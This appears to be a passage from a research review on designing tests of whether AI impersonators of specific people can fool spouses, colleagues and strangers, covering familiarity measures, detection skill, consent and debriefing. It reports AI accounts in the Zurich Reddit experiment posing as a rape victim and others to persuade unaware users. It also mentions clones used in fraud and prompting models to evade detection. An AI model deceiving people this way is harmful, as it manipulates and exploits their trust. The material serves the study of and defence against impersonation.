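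A system might get emotion wrong, but knowing the voice may not help listeners much there either. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners identified emotions in AI-generated Mandarin speech. They were more accurate with familiar voices than with strangers' voices when the speech was happy, but the researchers detected no difference for the other emotions. They were also slower to respond to fearful speech in a familiar voice. The experiment didn't test whether listeners could detect clones, but fear is the emotion a fraudster would need to convey when posing as a grandson in trouble.

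### Does knowing a celebrity's voice help?

Hope McVean of Lancaster University suggests in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, that familiarity with a voice may make people worse at detecting clones of it. In her preliminary results from 120 participants, listeners correctly identified 63% of the AI-generated clips of Donald Trump and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a technology YouTuber with a smaller following. McVean thinks a familiar voice reminds listeners of their opinion of the speaker. One listener called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded that it must be the real Trump.

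This is weak evidence about familiarity, because McVean compared two speakers rather than two groups of judges. Trump's clone may have been better, or his way of speaking may be easier to imitate. The percentages also cover only the fake clips, so the gap could come from response bias alone. McVean plans to study clones of friends and family next.

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero et al., 2025) came closer to a matched comparison. In this study, 28 native Spanish speakers judged 80 clips, half real and half cloned. Some clips came from celebrity interviews, and after each of these, the listeners said whether they knew the voice. The same celebrity could be familiar to some listeners but not others, so the researchers could account for some clips being harder than others.

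For Spanish celebrities, listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not. This difference was not significant, but the study could easily have missed a useful advantage from knowing the voice. Each listener heard only 20 of these clips. Even if every answer were independent and half involved familiar voices, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points. A yes-or-no question about knowing the voice also groups devoted fans with people who have heard it once or twice, whereas a scale of closeness would separate them.

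López-Jareño and colleagues cite a survey that Wenger and colleagues reported in 2021, in which 200 participants were right about 80% of the time with familiar voices but only 50% with unfamiliar ones. Cloning systems were worse then, so people who knew the speaker may have had more mistakes to notice.

The kind of speech mattered more than familiarity in the Spanish test. Listeners identified 71% of the cloned interviews as clones, but only 51% of the cloned audiobooks. López-Jareño and colleagues suggest that hesitations and other features of spontaneous speech are harder to copy.

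None of these three studies tested how well people detect a clone of someone they know personally. Other researchers have made simulated scam calls with relatives' cloned voices, but they were studying how people respond when they don't expect a fake.

### Familiar faces

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with celebrity portraits. The researchers used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E to make a fake portrait to match each of 100 real ones. Then 115 people each saw portraits of 100 celebrities, and decided which portraits were real. Half were fake. The screen named each celebrity, and viewers rated how familiar they already were with the face. In a second experiment, 127 other people did the same task with two more photographs, labelled as real, beside each portrait.

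The percentages below are the researchers' estimates for viewers at the two ends of the familiarity scale, and d′ and c are calculated from them. A negative c means viewers tended to answer "real".

| What viewers saw | Familiarity | Real portraits accepted | Fakes accepted (pass rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait alone | Lowest | 59% | 66% | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Portrait alone | Highest | 79% | 71% | 0.25 | −0.68 |
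| Portrait and two real photographs | Lowest | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Portrait and two real photographs | Highest | 69% | 43% | 0.67 | −0.16 |

In the first experiment, viewers who knew the face were slightly better at telling real from fake, but they were also more inclined to answer "real". They accepted many more of the real portraits, and the pass rate for fakes rose from 66% to 71%. The pass rate alone would therefore suggest that familiarity makes people worse at spotting fakes. The same thing may have happened with McVean's clips of Trump, but we can't tell from her figures.

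Familiarity raised d′ by about 0.4 in both experiments. Seeing two labelled photographs raised it by about as much for people who hardly knew the face. In a third experiment, viewers saw three unlabelled images of a celebrity and had to say which one was fake, if any. When there was a fake, viewers with the lowest familiarity found it 22% of the time and those with the highest found it 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

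Kramer and colleagues think that people who know a face well may be more tolerant of differences, because they have seen it change with lighting and expression. But famous people also probably appear more often in the images used to train the generator, so the fakes may have been best for the faces viewers knew best. That would hide some of the benefit of knowing a face.

### What carries over to text?

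The matched-control design works just as well with messages as with voices. Guo and colleagues used a simple form of it by giving friends and strangers the same replies to rank, though with only one target and twelve judges. A tester with several targets could have each judge serve in both groups. If Ana knows Ben and Carla knows David, Ana can judge Ben's messages as a friend and David's as a stranger, while Carla does the opposite. A judge who is unusually good at spotting AI would then improve both groups' results.

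Testers could also adapt the brief training in Kanber's study by letting some strangers read a few genuine messages before judging, then comparing them with friends and with strangers who have read none. This would show how much of a friend's advantage comes from knowing the target and how much anyone could pick up in ten minutes.

Testers also need to give every group the same mix of real and fake material. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two sets of listeners. Listeners called the recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the other clips were clones. Friends may likewise doubt genuine messages that are mixed with good imitations.

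The sizes of the familiarity effects in the voice studies do not carry over to chat, because those studies deliberately left out much of what a friend could use there. López-Jareño and colleagues had each clone say exactly the same words as the real speaker. In Lavan's study, the voices read sentences about rainbows. Listeners had no chance to notice a wrong opinion or an invented holiday, so a friend reading messages might do better than the celebrity results suggest.

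On the other hand, the 91% for partners depended on the sound of an "um", and a typed "um" looks the same whoever wrote it. Couples who live together also hear each other often but may not write to each other much, and texting frequency predicted success in Shi and colleagues' chats.

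## How should a judge's familiarity with the person be measured?

If the AI is impersonating Maria, two of her colleagues can know very different things about her. One has shared an office with her for ten years, while the other has met her twice but reads her messages every morning. The label "colleague" combines at least five quantities: how close the judge feels to her, how many years they have known each other, how often they are in contact, how much of that contact happens in the medium being tested, and how well the judge knows her opinions or published work.

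According to *Assessing self–other agreement and dyadic adjustment in marital dyads* (2024), couples whose ratings of each other match tend to be better adjusted to the marriage and more satisfied with it. Spouses may therefore differ a good deal in how accurately they see their partners, even if they have all been married for thirty years.

Defining the labels more carefully doesn't solve the problem. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* (2021), a study of when people take the blame for others, defined a friend for participants as someone they had known for at least a year, trusted, confided in and knew very well. It defined an acquaintance as someone they had not spoken to often, did not trust and did not know well. A colleague who has talked to Maria every day for five years without ever confiding in her fits neither definition.

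### The measures in use

Shi and colleagues asked their judges to place themselves on two seven-point scales:

| Score | How close are you to the target? | How often do you text with the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strangers | Never |
| 2 | Acquaintances | Very rarely, such as season's greetings |
| 3 | Between acquaintances and good friends | Once or twice a month |
| 4 | Good friends | Once or twice a week |
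| 5 | Core college friends, childhood friends or somewhat close family | 5 to 10 times a week |
| 6 | Best friend | Between 5 and 7 on this scale |
| 7 | Close family | All the time |

The researchers sensibly asked about closeness and texting separately, and they also had the targets check the answers. But the closeness scale mixes the kind of relationship with its depth. A man who tells his best friend everything and sees his brother once a year has to give the best friend a 6 and may well give the brother a 7. A wife, a mother and a sister would probably all get a 7. This may partly explain why closeness did not predict accuracy.

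The texting scale is clearer, but it has no option for people who text three or four times a week. It also doesn't measure how long a judge has been texting the target. Both questions were optional.

Wellyanto and colleagues measured *tie strength*, sociology's term for the strength of a relationship. Earlier research had found that its best single indicator is closeness, meaning how emotionally intense the relationship feels. The researchers therefore had both people in each pair rate this intensity from 1 to 5, and averaged the two ratings. Averaging keeps one person's enthusiasm from determining the score, but it also hides disagreement. If an admirer rates the relationship 5 and Maria rates it 1, their average is 3, the same as for two people who both chose 3. Testers should keep both ratings, because what matters in a test is how well the judge knows the target, and the admirer may have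 read everything Maria ever posted.

Tie strength also doesn't capture which side of a person the judge has seen in writing. When Wellyanto and colleagues built early versions of their AI impersonator from only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, the impersonator was polite and reserved. A version that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. His mother and a former date might both text him often and still expect quite different messages from him.

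Guo and colleagues required judges to have been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and excluded immediate relatives, rather than rating familiarity on a scale. This rule keeps out new acquaintances, but it also excludes a partner of two years, and it treats someone who chats with the volunteer daily the same as an old schoolfriend who writes only on birthdays.

For a public figure, familiarity can come entirely from reading. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked whether people had read none of Dennett's work, up to 100 pages, 101 to 1,000 pages, or more than 1,000. The top band includes both people who had read two or three books and anyone who had read all the works used to train the model, which came to about two million words, or perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 pages.

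The groups also matched this measure poorly. Dennett or one of the researchers nominated the experts, but the top band included about three times as many blog readers as experts. Page counts also leave out what people learn about a writer in person, such as Dennett's habit of calling fellow philosophers by their first names.

Psychologists have tested measures of closeness more thoroughly than these studies did. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, examined several of them with 772 Americans. The quickest is the Inclusion of the Other in the Self scale, in which people choose from seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles the pair that best describes their relationship. This takes less than a minute. The answers correlated strongly (0.85) with an index the researchers built from several longer questionnaires.

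One of those questionnaires, the Relationship Closeness Inventory, has 69 questions and separately scores how much time two people spend together, how many different things they do together and how much one influences the other. The time score is based on the hours they spent alone together in the past week. A couple who live together could score near the top without ever having messaged each other, so a tester who uses either measure still has to ask about messages.

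### A close sister and a distant colleague

These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Ruth has known her sister Maria for 38 years and sees her every Sunday, but gets only about two messages a month from her. Tom joined Maria's company two years ago and has never had lunch with her, but he reads about 20 of her messages in a team chat every working day.

| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
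|---|---|---|
| Closeness (Shi and colleagues) | 7 | 2 |
| Texting frequency (Shi and colleagues) | 3 | Anything from 1 to 7, depending on whether reading a team chat counts |
| Tie strength (Wellyanto and colleagues) | Both say 5, average 5 | He says 2, she says 1, average 1.5 |
| Three-year rule (Guo and colleagues) | Excluded as a relative | Excluded as too recent |
| Maria's messages read in two years | About 48 | About 8,800 |

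Ruth is closer to Maria in the ordinary sense, but Tom has read more than 180 times as many of Maria's recent messages. Which of them is harder to fool probably depends on the message. If an impersonator opens a message about a late invoice with "I hope you're well", Tom may notice that Maria never does. If it writes that Maria is worried about their father's driving, Ruth knows that he sold the car last spring. A tester who put Ruth in a "close" group and Tom in a "distant" one could find that closeness helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on which messages the test included.

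### When does knowing someone longer help?

Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades by asking people to rate someone else's personality. Ratings often become more accurate the longer the rater has known the person, a pattern called the *acquaintance effect*. But the length of the relationship seems to matter less than the kind of relationship.

The best evidence comes from Connelly and Ones (2010), *An Other Perspective on Personality*, which combined results from 263 samples in which family, friends, strangers and others had rated a total of 44,178 people. They judged accuracy by whether raters agreed with one another, agreed with the person's own ratings, and predicted the person's behaviour. Raters who saw the person more often were somewhat more accurate, but only those personally close to the person were much more accurate. Connelly and Ones also describe earlier studies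 in which agreement among raters who began as strangers did not increase as they saw more of the person.

Closeness helped judges most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability. Even strangers can judge fairly well how outgoing someone is. Closeness made little difference for agreeableness, possibly because people try to look agreeable to everyone.

This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that texting frequency predicted accuracy and closeness did not. But rating a personality is a different task from recognising someone's messages. Anyone who reads enough of Maria's messages can learn how she types, but she usually has to confide in people before they learn what she worries about. If so, closeness should help most with messages about feelings and private opinions, and texting frequency with small talk. A tester could check this by recording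 both measures and including both kinds of message.

Friends can also be worse judges than strangers. In an experiment from *Assessing the accuracy of self-reported self-talk* (2015), 52 people estimated how often a friend talks to themselves, and 36 did the same for a stranger. On one of two questionnaires, the friends' estimates were further off on average, which the researchers had not expected. This was the only significant difference among several comparisons, so it may be a fluke. Still, people can know someone for years without learning about everything that person does.

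Years of acquaintance measure a judge's opportunity to learn about the target rather than what the judge has learned. A tester can measure that knowledge more directly by asking the target and the judge the same ten questions about the target's opinions and counting how many answers match. These questions should differ from those in the test, or the judge will have already practiced on the test questions.

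### Skill at spotting AI text

Some judges can catch an AI impersonator without knowing anything about the target. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had nine freelancers read 60 non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half under the same headlines. The freelancers received no training and were never told which answers were right.

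Four of them did not use AI models, or used them only for non-writing tasks. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing (d′ of about 0.1). The other five often used AI for writing tasks such as editing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 4% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.2). In the terms used here, the pass rate was 43% with the first group and 7% with the second.

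These five may not be typical of people who write with AI. The researchers found one freelancer who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with a similar background. The articles were also much longer than a chat message, which gave readers more chances to notice something. But the gap is far larger than any difference between friends and strangers in the impersonation studies, so even a weaker form of this skill could outweigh the effect of knowing the target.

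Suppose that heavy AI users are right in 85% of trials and everyone else in 60%, whether or not they know Maria. A tester recruits Maria's colleagues at a software company, 80% of whom are heavy users, and her relatives, 20% of whom are. The colleagues will be right 80% of the time (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%) and the relatives 65%. The colleagues will seem to know Maria's writing better than her family does, although knowing her made no difference. With a different mix of judges, differences in AI use could hide a real advantage for relatives.

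Asking judges how much they use AI helps, but the wording matters. Shi and colleagues used a seven-point scale, from never having heard of AI assistants to using them often and knowing how they work. A programmer who uses AI only for code could score 7 and still be as poor at spotting AI prose as the freelancers who didn't use it for writing. Asking judges how confident they are doesn't help much. The freelancers who were practically guessing rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, and the skilled group rated theirs at 4.4.

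The skill also doesn't always transfer from one model to another. One of the five skilled freelancers caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, another OpenAI model. When the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human, the same freelancer caught none. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles as AI-written when the rest of the batch came from Claude. All of these models date from 2024, so even people who could reliably spot their writing may struggle with current models.

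It is therefore better to test the skill than to ask about it. Before the main test, each judge could sort 20 messages, half written by people they don't know and half by the model that will imitate Maria. If judges must not learn that AI is involved, the tester can run this sorting task after the main test instead. The tester can then compare friends and strangers who are equally good at spotting AI. As another check, some of the impersonators could be human. If friends also do better than strangers at catching a human who imitates Maria, skill at spotting AI can't be the reason.

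### Why forensic examiners are not closer judges

Forensic examiners usually don't know the target at all, so they shouldn't be placed above spouses on a scale of familiarity. A ranking that runs from strangers through colleagues and spouses to examiners, on the assumption that each group is harder to fool than the last, doesn't measure how well the judges know the target.

An examiner deciding whether Maria wrote a disputed message compares it with messages known to be hers. Authorship researchers look at features such as word choice, sentence length, grammar, typos, unusual spellings and emojis. Wellyanto and colleagues used these categories to classify what their players noticed about style. The examiner has only the documents provided, so the tester decides how much the examiner can know. An examiner with 5,000 of Maria's messages can check how often she uses a rare phrase, while one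 with 50 may never see it. The tester can't change how much Ruth knows, because her knowledge comes from 38 years with her sister.

Examiners and relatives can also catch different mistakes. If an impersonator describes an invented holiday perfectly in Maria's style, an examiner may find nothing wrong, but Ruth will know that the holiday never happened. If it gets every fact right but uses semicolons, which Maria never does, the examiner may notice while Ruth doesn't.

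The freelancers in the study by Russell and colleagues also worked from documents alone. The majority vote of the five skilled ones was wrong on only one of 300 articles from several models. This shows that people can find a lot in a text without knowing its author, but the freelancers only had to decide whether a human or an AI had written it. An examiner has to decide whether Maria wrote the text or whether an AI or another person did.

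The Dennett experts were more like friends than examiners because they had to rely on what they remembered of Dennett's work. Schwitzgebel and colleagues told them not to look at books, notes or the internet. If they had been allowed to, the test would have measured how well they compare documents. Testers who use examiners should report the examiners' results separately and state how much genuine material the examiners had and how long they spent on it.

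### What to ask every judge

These questions cover the main quantities in a few minutes:

1. How do you know Maria, and in what year did you meet?
2. Which pair of circles best describes your relationship with her? (Maria answers this about the judge too.)
3. On how many of the past 30 days did you talk to her in person or by phone?
4. About how many of her messages did you read in the past 30 days in the medium we are testing? Were they private messages, family chats or work messages?
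5. For how many years have you been reading her messages at about this rate?
6. About how many pages of her published work have you read, if she has published any?
7. How would she answer these ten questions about her opinions? (Maria answers them too.)
8. How often do you use AI to write or edit text, and which systems do you use?

Judges should answer the questions about familiarity before the test, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study, because someone who has just been fooled may decide they weren't so close to Maria after all. If the test must be kept secret, the question about AI can wait until the end. If the judge and Maria both agree, the tester can also check the message count on their phones, since people are unlikely to remember it accurately.

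Wherever possible, judges should answer with numbers rather than categories. *Feeling ‘Right’ When You Feel Accepted* (2018), a study of daily interactions between people from different cultural groups, asked participants how long they had known the other person and offered five options, the longest of which was "more than a year". More than 70% of the answers fell into that option, so the researchers ended up with only two groups, people who had met within the past year and everyone else, and could not distinguish a friend of two years from a friend of twenty.

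A tester who records familiarity as a number can still group judges later, and will need those groups to report a threshold for each audience. The tester should set the group boundaries before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep moving the line between "close" and "distant" until the two groups differ. If familiarity is measured by message count, the difference between 10 and 100 messages probably matters much more than the difference between 8,710 and 8,800. Using the logarithm of the count accounts for this by treating each tenfold increase as an equal step.

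Even with good measures, a tester can't tell which kind of familiarity matters if every judge who scores high on one measure scores high on all of them. Many spouses, for example, will be close to the target, have known them for years and text them daily. To separate these effects, the tester needs some judges like Ruth and Tom, who score high on one measure and low on another.

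## How are spouses, colleagues and strangers recruited, and who must consent?

Judges are invited and can decline, and the person being imitated can also refuse. Other people whose messages appear in that person's chats rarely get the chance to refuse, although an impersonator built from those chats draws on their words too.

### Spouses

Each target has only one spouse, so the tester can't replace a spouse who declines or works out what is going on halfway through. A tester who wants thirty spouses as judges needs thirty married targets and an impersonator for each. If the partners in each couple judge impersonations of each other, the tester needs only fifteen couples, but still thirty impersonators.

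Couples can also discuss the test between sessions. If Maria's husband judges one set of messages on Monday and another on Thursday, he can ask her in between what she wrote. Keeping the partners apart and finishing in one sitting is safer. Wellyanto and colleagues put their players in separate rooms, and gave those who joined remotely individual video-call rooms with the cameras and microphones off. If a test has to run over several days, the tester can ask couples not to discuss it, then ask at the end whether they did, making clear that they won't be penalized for saying yes.

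If a husband mistakes the machine for his wife, either of them may see it as a reflection on their marriage. Telling both beforehand that people often mistake someone they know for a machine should help. Shi and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every chat, which is probably too blunt for spouses. The tester can instead ask each partner in private whether they want their own results and whether the other may see them. Inviting partners separately also lets either one decline without having to explain why to the other.

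The impersonator might also reveal private information. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used contained Tinder and Hinge messages, and a spouse is the person most likely to ask about the past and be hurt by the answer. A facilitator watched every AI session and could stop it if the system leaked private information. No leaks occurred, but the players were friends discussing how to rescue an elephant. A test in which spouses talk freely about their lives would need a stricter filter, and the target should be able to remove conversations from the archive without telling anyone why.

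### Colleagues

If Maria runs the department, her staff may feel they can't turn down an invitation from her. The Common Rule, which covers most federally funded research on people in the United States, requires researchers to seek consent in circumstances that minimise coercion and undue influence. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore send the invitation, and neither Maria nor the employer should learn who declined or who was fooled. Otherwise, an employee who mistakes the AI for Maria might worry about looking careless with company security.

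Rank can also affect how colleagues judge. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, one friend became suspicious when he called a player incompetent and the player didn't push back, because the author would have. A junior employee who thinks the partner may really be Maria is unlikely to insult her. Testers should record whether each colleague is senior to the target, junior or at the same level.

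Maria can't consent on behalf of her employer or its clients to the use of her work messages. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers whose devices have AI that can read and send messages to keep per-message approval switched on, use only firm devices to communicate with clients, and keep highly sensitive matters out of text messages. To copy a team chat, a tester needs the employer's written permission and may still have to leave out whole client projects. If those projects are left out, the impersonator will know less about Maria's work than a thief who has broken into her account, so the test may make her colleagues look harder to fool than they are.

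### Strangers

Strangers are easy to hire online, but the tester can't see whether they paste the messages into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If they do, their answers reflect the chatbot's judgment instead of their own. A bonus for correct answers may make judges more careful, but it also rewards this kind of cheating.

Judges have less opportunity to use AI for help in live chats with a short time limit than when they work through a list of texts. The tester can also guarantee payment before asking judges whether they used AI, and run a few of the sessions in person. If supervised strangers do much worse than unsupervised ones, outside help is one possible reason.

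Strangers also need a short profile of the target, like the one that Guo and colleagues provided. Without it, they can judge only whether the writer seems human. Maria's profile might include her age (41), her job managing a warehouse in Leeds, and her two children. A stranger could then doubt a message that mentions her student flat.

Maria has to approve the profile, because strangers will read about her life in it. Changing her name and employer will often protect her with little effect on the test. Friends may not know all the facts in the profile, so the tester should show it to them too, so that both groups start with at least that information.

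### When the target chooses the judges

Most researchers find judges through the target or through their own university, which makes it easy to reach people who know each other. In the AI test by Wellyanto and colleagues, the target was the lead author, who chose the participants from his own social network. All twenty were men aged 24 to 41, including seven software engineers and six PhD students, and they had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers acknowledge that this arrangement could bias the results, and recommend using a target from outside the research team and recruiting judges independently.

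Shi and colleagues recruited mostly computer science students in their early twenties as judges. They suggest this made the test stricter, because such people should be better at spotting AI. That is plausible, since experience with AI predicted accuracy in their data, but it makes the pass rates a poor guide to how well a target's grandparents would spot the AI.

Targets may also prefer friends who answer messages quickly and won't mind a prank, which can skew the result. Suppose Maria has 60 friends. Twenty text her every week and would catch the impersonator 80% of the time, while the other forty rarely text her and would catch it 55% of the time. The average across all her friends is 63%. If she picks fifteen weekly texters and five of the others, the test will give about 74%. If she avoids her closest friends because she doesn't want to deceive them, the result will be too low instead.

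Maria would do better to list everyone who meets the group's definition, such as all friends who have messaged her in the past year. She can cross out anyone she has good reason not to involve, such as a friend who has just been bereaved. The tester then picks at random from the remaining names and reports how many people Maria crossed out, how many were invited and how many accepted. People can still refuse, so the sample won't be perfect, but readers can see where it might be skewed.

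### Three consents

The target, the judges and the people in the target's archive take different risks, so the tester needs to deal with each separately.

**The target** agrees to let someone build an AI that writes as her. She needs to know which messages it will use, which company's servers will process them, who will talk to it and when the tester will delete it. She should also be able to stop the test at any time. Shi and colleagues gave their targets unusual control by letting them run the processing software themselves, so that nobody else saw their raw messages, and block anything the AI produced from their data.

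Some of the burden on the target is hard to foresee. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author prepared his archive by rereading intimate exchanges with former partners and confidences from friends, some of whom had since died. A target who agrees to share ten years of messages may feel differently after going through them, so the tester should ask for her consent again at that point.

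The judges consent to take part, to let researchers analyse what they write and, in some designs, to be misled. Their chats with the impersonator may contain secrets they thought they were telling the real person.

The archive includes messages that other people wrote to Maria, and she can't consent for them. Shi et al. and Wellyanto et al. dealt with this in opposite ways.

| | Shi and colleagues | Wellyanto and colleagues |
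|---|---|---|
| Whose messages did they use? | Only those of people who explicitly agreed | Those of 2,949 people who had not explicitly agreed |
| Who could see the raw messages? | The targets who supplied them | The lead author, who was the target |
| Main safeguards | Permission, and control by the target | Removing names and sensitive conversations, a live moderator, destroying the data |
| Main cost to the test | Less material to learn from | Some knowledge removed; nobody can rerun the system |

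Shi and colleagues' approach is easier to defend, because everyone whose words went into the impersonator had a say. But it probably weakens the impersonator. The pass rate of their fine-tuned system with memories rose from 25% with 500 examples to 35% with 4,000 and 44% with all the usable messages. A fraudster who has stolen Maria's phone won't delete the conversations of people who object, so a test limited to conversations with people who consent may understate what the fraudster could do. That limit may also distort her style if friends agree and former partners don't.

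Wellyanto and colleagues kept messages from almost every part of the author's life, from family chats to dating apps. His archive held 434,085 messages. He had written 39% of them, so about 265,000 came from other people. The researchers replaced names with codes, deleted the key and removed conversations the author considered sensitive. No researcher except the author saw the correspondents' messages. A university ethics board and published guidelines for research on one's own life informed this approach. The argument for it is that asking every correspondent for consent was hardly possible, that none of their words appeared in the chats with the impersonator, and that the full archive makes a personal impersonator worth testing.

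These safeguards limit the harm to the correspondents, but they aren't a substitute for permission. Someone who told the author about an illness in 2015 had no chance to object when he uploaded the conversation, without names, to a Google service a decade later. Even with names removed, a mutual friend could recognise someone from a story. Removing names can also make the impersonation less realistic because, as Wellyanto and colleagues note, a system without access to names may fail to recall useful facts. The moderator may also have changed how people talked.

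A tester could ask permission only from the people in the longest conversations and drop the short ones, with little loss of material. In the author's archive, three-quarters of the conversations contained 20 messages or fewer, and together these held at most about 16% of all the messages. For people who can't be reached, the tester could keep only the target's side of the conversation, although her replies may still reveal what they told her.

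Asking permission can also spoil the test. If Maria's husband is both a judge and her most frequent correspondent, he will know to expect an AI once he is asked to let one train on their chats. The tester could request his messages for a study of how people write and explain the AI later, but then her husband hasn't agreed to how they are actually used. It is fairer to leave his conversation out until after the debriefing, though the impersonator he judges then won't have been trained on how Maria writes to him.

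### The Apple Messages dispute

The same conflict arose for ordinary users in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that gives ChatGPT access to Apple Messages on Macs. The person who installs the plugin has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). The plugin can find and write messages, and it can also summarise whom a user talks to and what about, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*.

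Security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that the plugin can work like spyware against people who rely on private communication. Sataua's correspondents would never learn that he had let a third party read their messages. Encryption wouldn't help them, because it protects messages in transit between devices, and ChatGPT reads them after they arrive. Walsh sees a difference between letting a third party into a conversation and breaking someone's trust by sharing a screenshot of a private message, which people have always been able to do.

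OpenAI replied that the plugin runs locally by default, doesn't index a user's messages and reads them only when a request requires it. Content from the messages reaches OpenAI's cloud storage if the user chooses to keep the ChatGPT conversation there. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was a little too strong, since the feature is off until the user grants permission, but he still considered the risk significant.

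Richardson's point addresses the charge that the software deceives its user, but not the complaint on behalf of everyone else. Apple has since promised stricter controls on Full Disk Access, one of the permissions the plugin needs. In Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, the company warns that such access can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with. But the remedy it describes is more explicit action by the user, which gives those people no way to refuse. The available material is also growing. Engadget's *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained access to iCloud email and calendars in October 2026.

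Wellyanto and colleagues argue that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. They concede that a platform can't reach people who wrote ten years ago and have since left it. Testers can't wait for such controls. If a target offers an assistant that already reads her messages, the tester still has to decide what to do about her correspondents, because she gave the assistant permission only on her own behalf.

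### When may researchers hide the AI?

Judges who know an AI may be present read with more suspicion, so some tests need judges who don't know. Whether an ethics board will allow this depends mainly on the risk and on whether the judges have agreed to take part in a study at all.

Under the Common Rule, a board can let researchers leave out or change parts of the usual consent information if the study meets these conditions:

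- The risk is minimal, meaning roughly no greater than in daily life.
- The researchers couldn't practicably do the study otherwise.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, it couldn't practicably use a version without identities.
- The change doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants receive the missing information afterwards whenever that is appropriate.

Brief, harmless experiments with adults can be exempt from most of the regulation. If researchers mislead participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. Researchers can therefore write in the consent form, "We will not tell you everything about this study until it is over." Some judges will become a little suspicious, but they won't know what the researchers are withholding.

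In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the games between humans, who knew the rules, received an exemption, but the researchers obtained separate approval for the AI games to hide the AI until the end. In the last round, they also told the two friends that they were playing together, when each was alone with the author and the machine. The round before it was an ordinary game between humans, included only to keep up the pretence.

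The American Psychological Association's ethics code adds that psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no feasible alternative exists. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A tester therefore can't measure resistance to fraud by sending unsuspecting mothers messages in which a machine poses as their injured child and asks for hospital money. Mothers who know they are in an experiment can judge such messages, although their results are weaker evidence of what they would do in a real emergency.

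### What must debriefing do?

Under the association's code, psychologists should explain a deception to participants as early as is feasible, preferably when each person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. They must then let participants withdraw their data.

The judge in an impersonation test may have believed what the AI said, so the tester needs to do more than reveal that an AI took part. If the AI told Ruth, the judge, that Maria was thinking of moving abroad, Ruth needs to hear that Maria never said so. The tester should also go through which messages were Maria's, explain that Maria agreed to the deception, and tell Ruth whom to contact if she is upset later.

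Wellyanto and colleagues first interviewed the participants about their decisions, then asked whether they had suspected an AI, and only then read out a scripted explanation. If they had explained first, nobody could have given a reliable answer about earlier suspicions. They also paid each participant $10 for every round with the AI, whatever the result, which is fairer when the tester has secretly changed the opponent. In the games between humans, payment depended on winning, and three people lost every round and earned nothing.

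Friends of the same target talk to each other, so a judge who has learned the truth may warn one who hasn't been tested yet. The ethics code would allow the tester to delay the explanation until everyone has finished, but it is hard to justify leaving a sister with a false belief about the target for three weeks. The tester can avoid most of the problem by testing all of one target's judges within a day or two and asking those who have finished not to discuss it with the others.

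The right to withdraw can bias the results. Suppose the impersonator fools 8 of 20 judges, a pass rate of 40%. If three of the eight are embarrassed and withdraw their data, the rate falls to 5 of 17, or 29%. The tester must respect their decision, but can report how many judges withdrew and what the pass rate would have been if all of them had been fooled.

### The Reddit experiment

University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI can be without getting participants' consent. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew about the experiment.

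The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another AI model had guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The accounts did not imitate specific real people, so this was not an impersonation test in the sense used here. But the users faced the same kind of deception, and some may have disclosed their own abuse in reply to an invented account of it.

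The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it, and that telling users about the AI would have made the experiment impossible. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team decided against publishing the results, but only after the moderators had gone public and protests had followed.

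The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the persuasiveness of its models with downloaded posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users. That is a good answer to the argument that disclosure ruins the experiment, which will tempt any tester who wants unsuspecting judges. A tester who plans to send AI messages to Maria's colleagues in secret should likewise explain why the test can't use volunteers who have agreed to be misled. The Zurich team checked each message, which can keep out dangerous content but doesn't give anyone the chance to refuse.

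### What does European law require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to purely personal or household uses of personal data, so Maria may search her own old messages. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption doesn't itself grant permission and is unlikely to cover research. A university in the EU that builds an impersonator from her archive needs a legal basis for using her correspondents' messages as well as her own.

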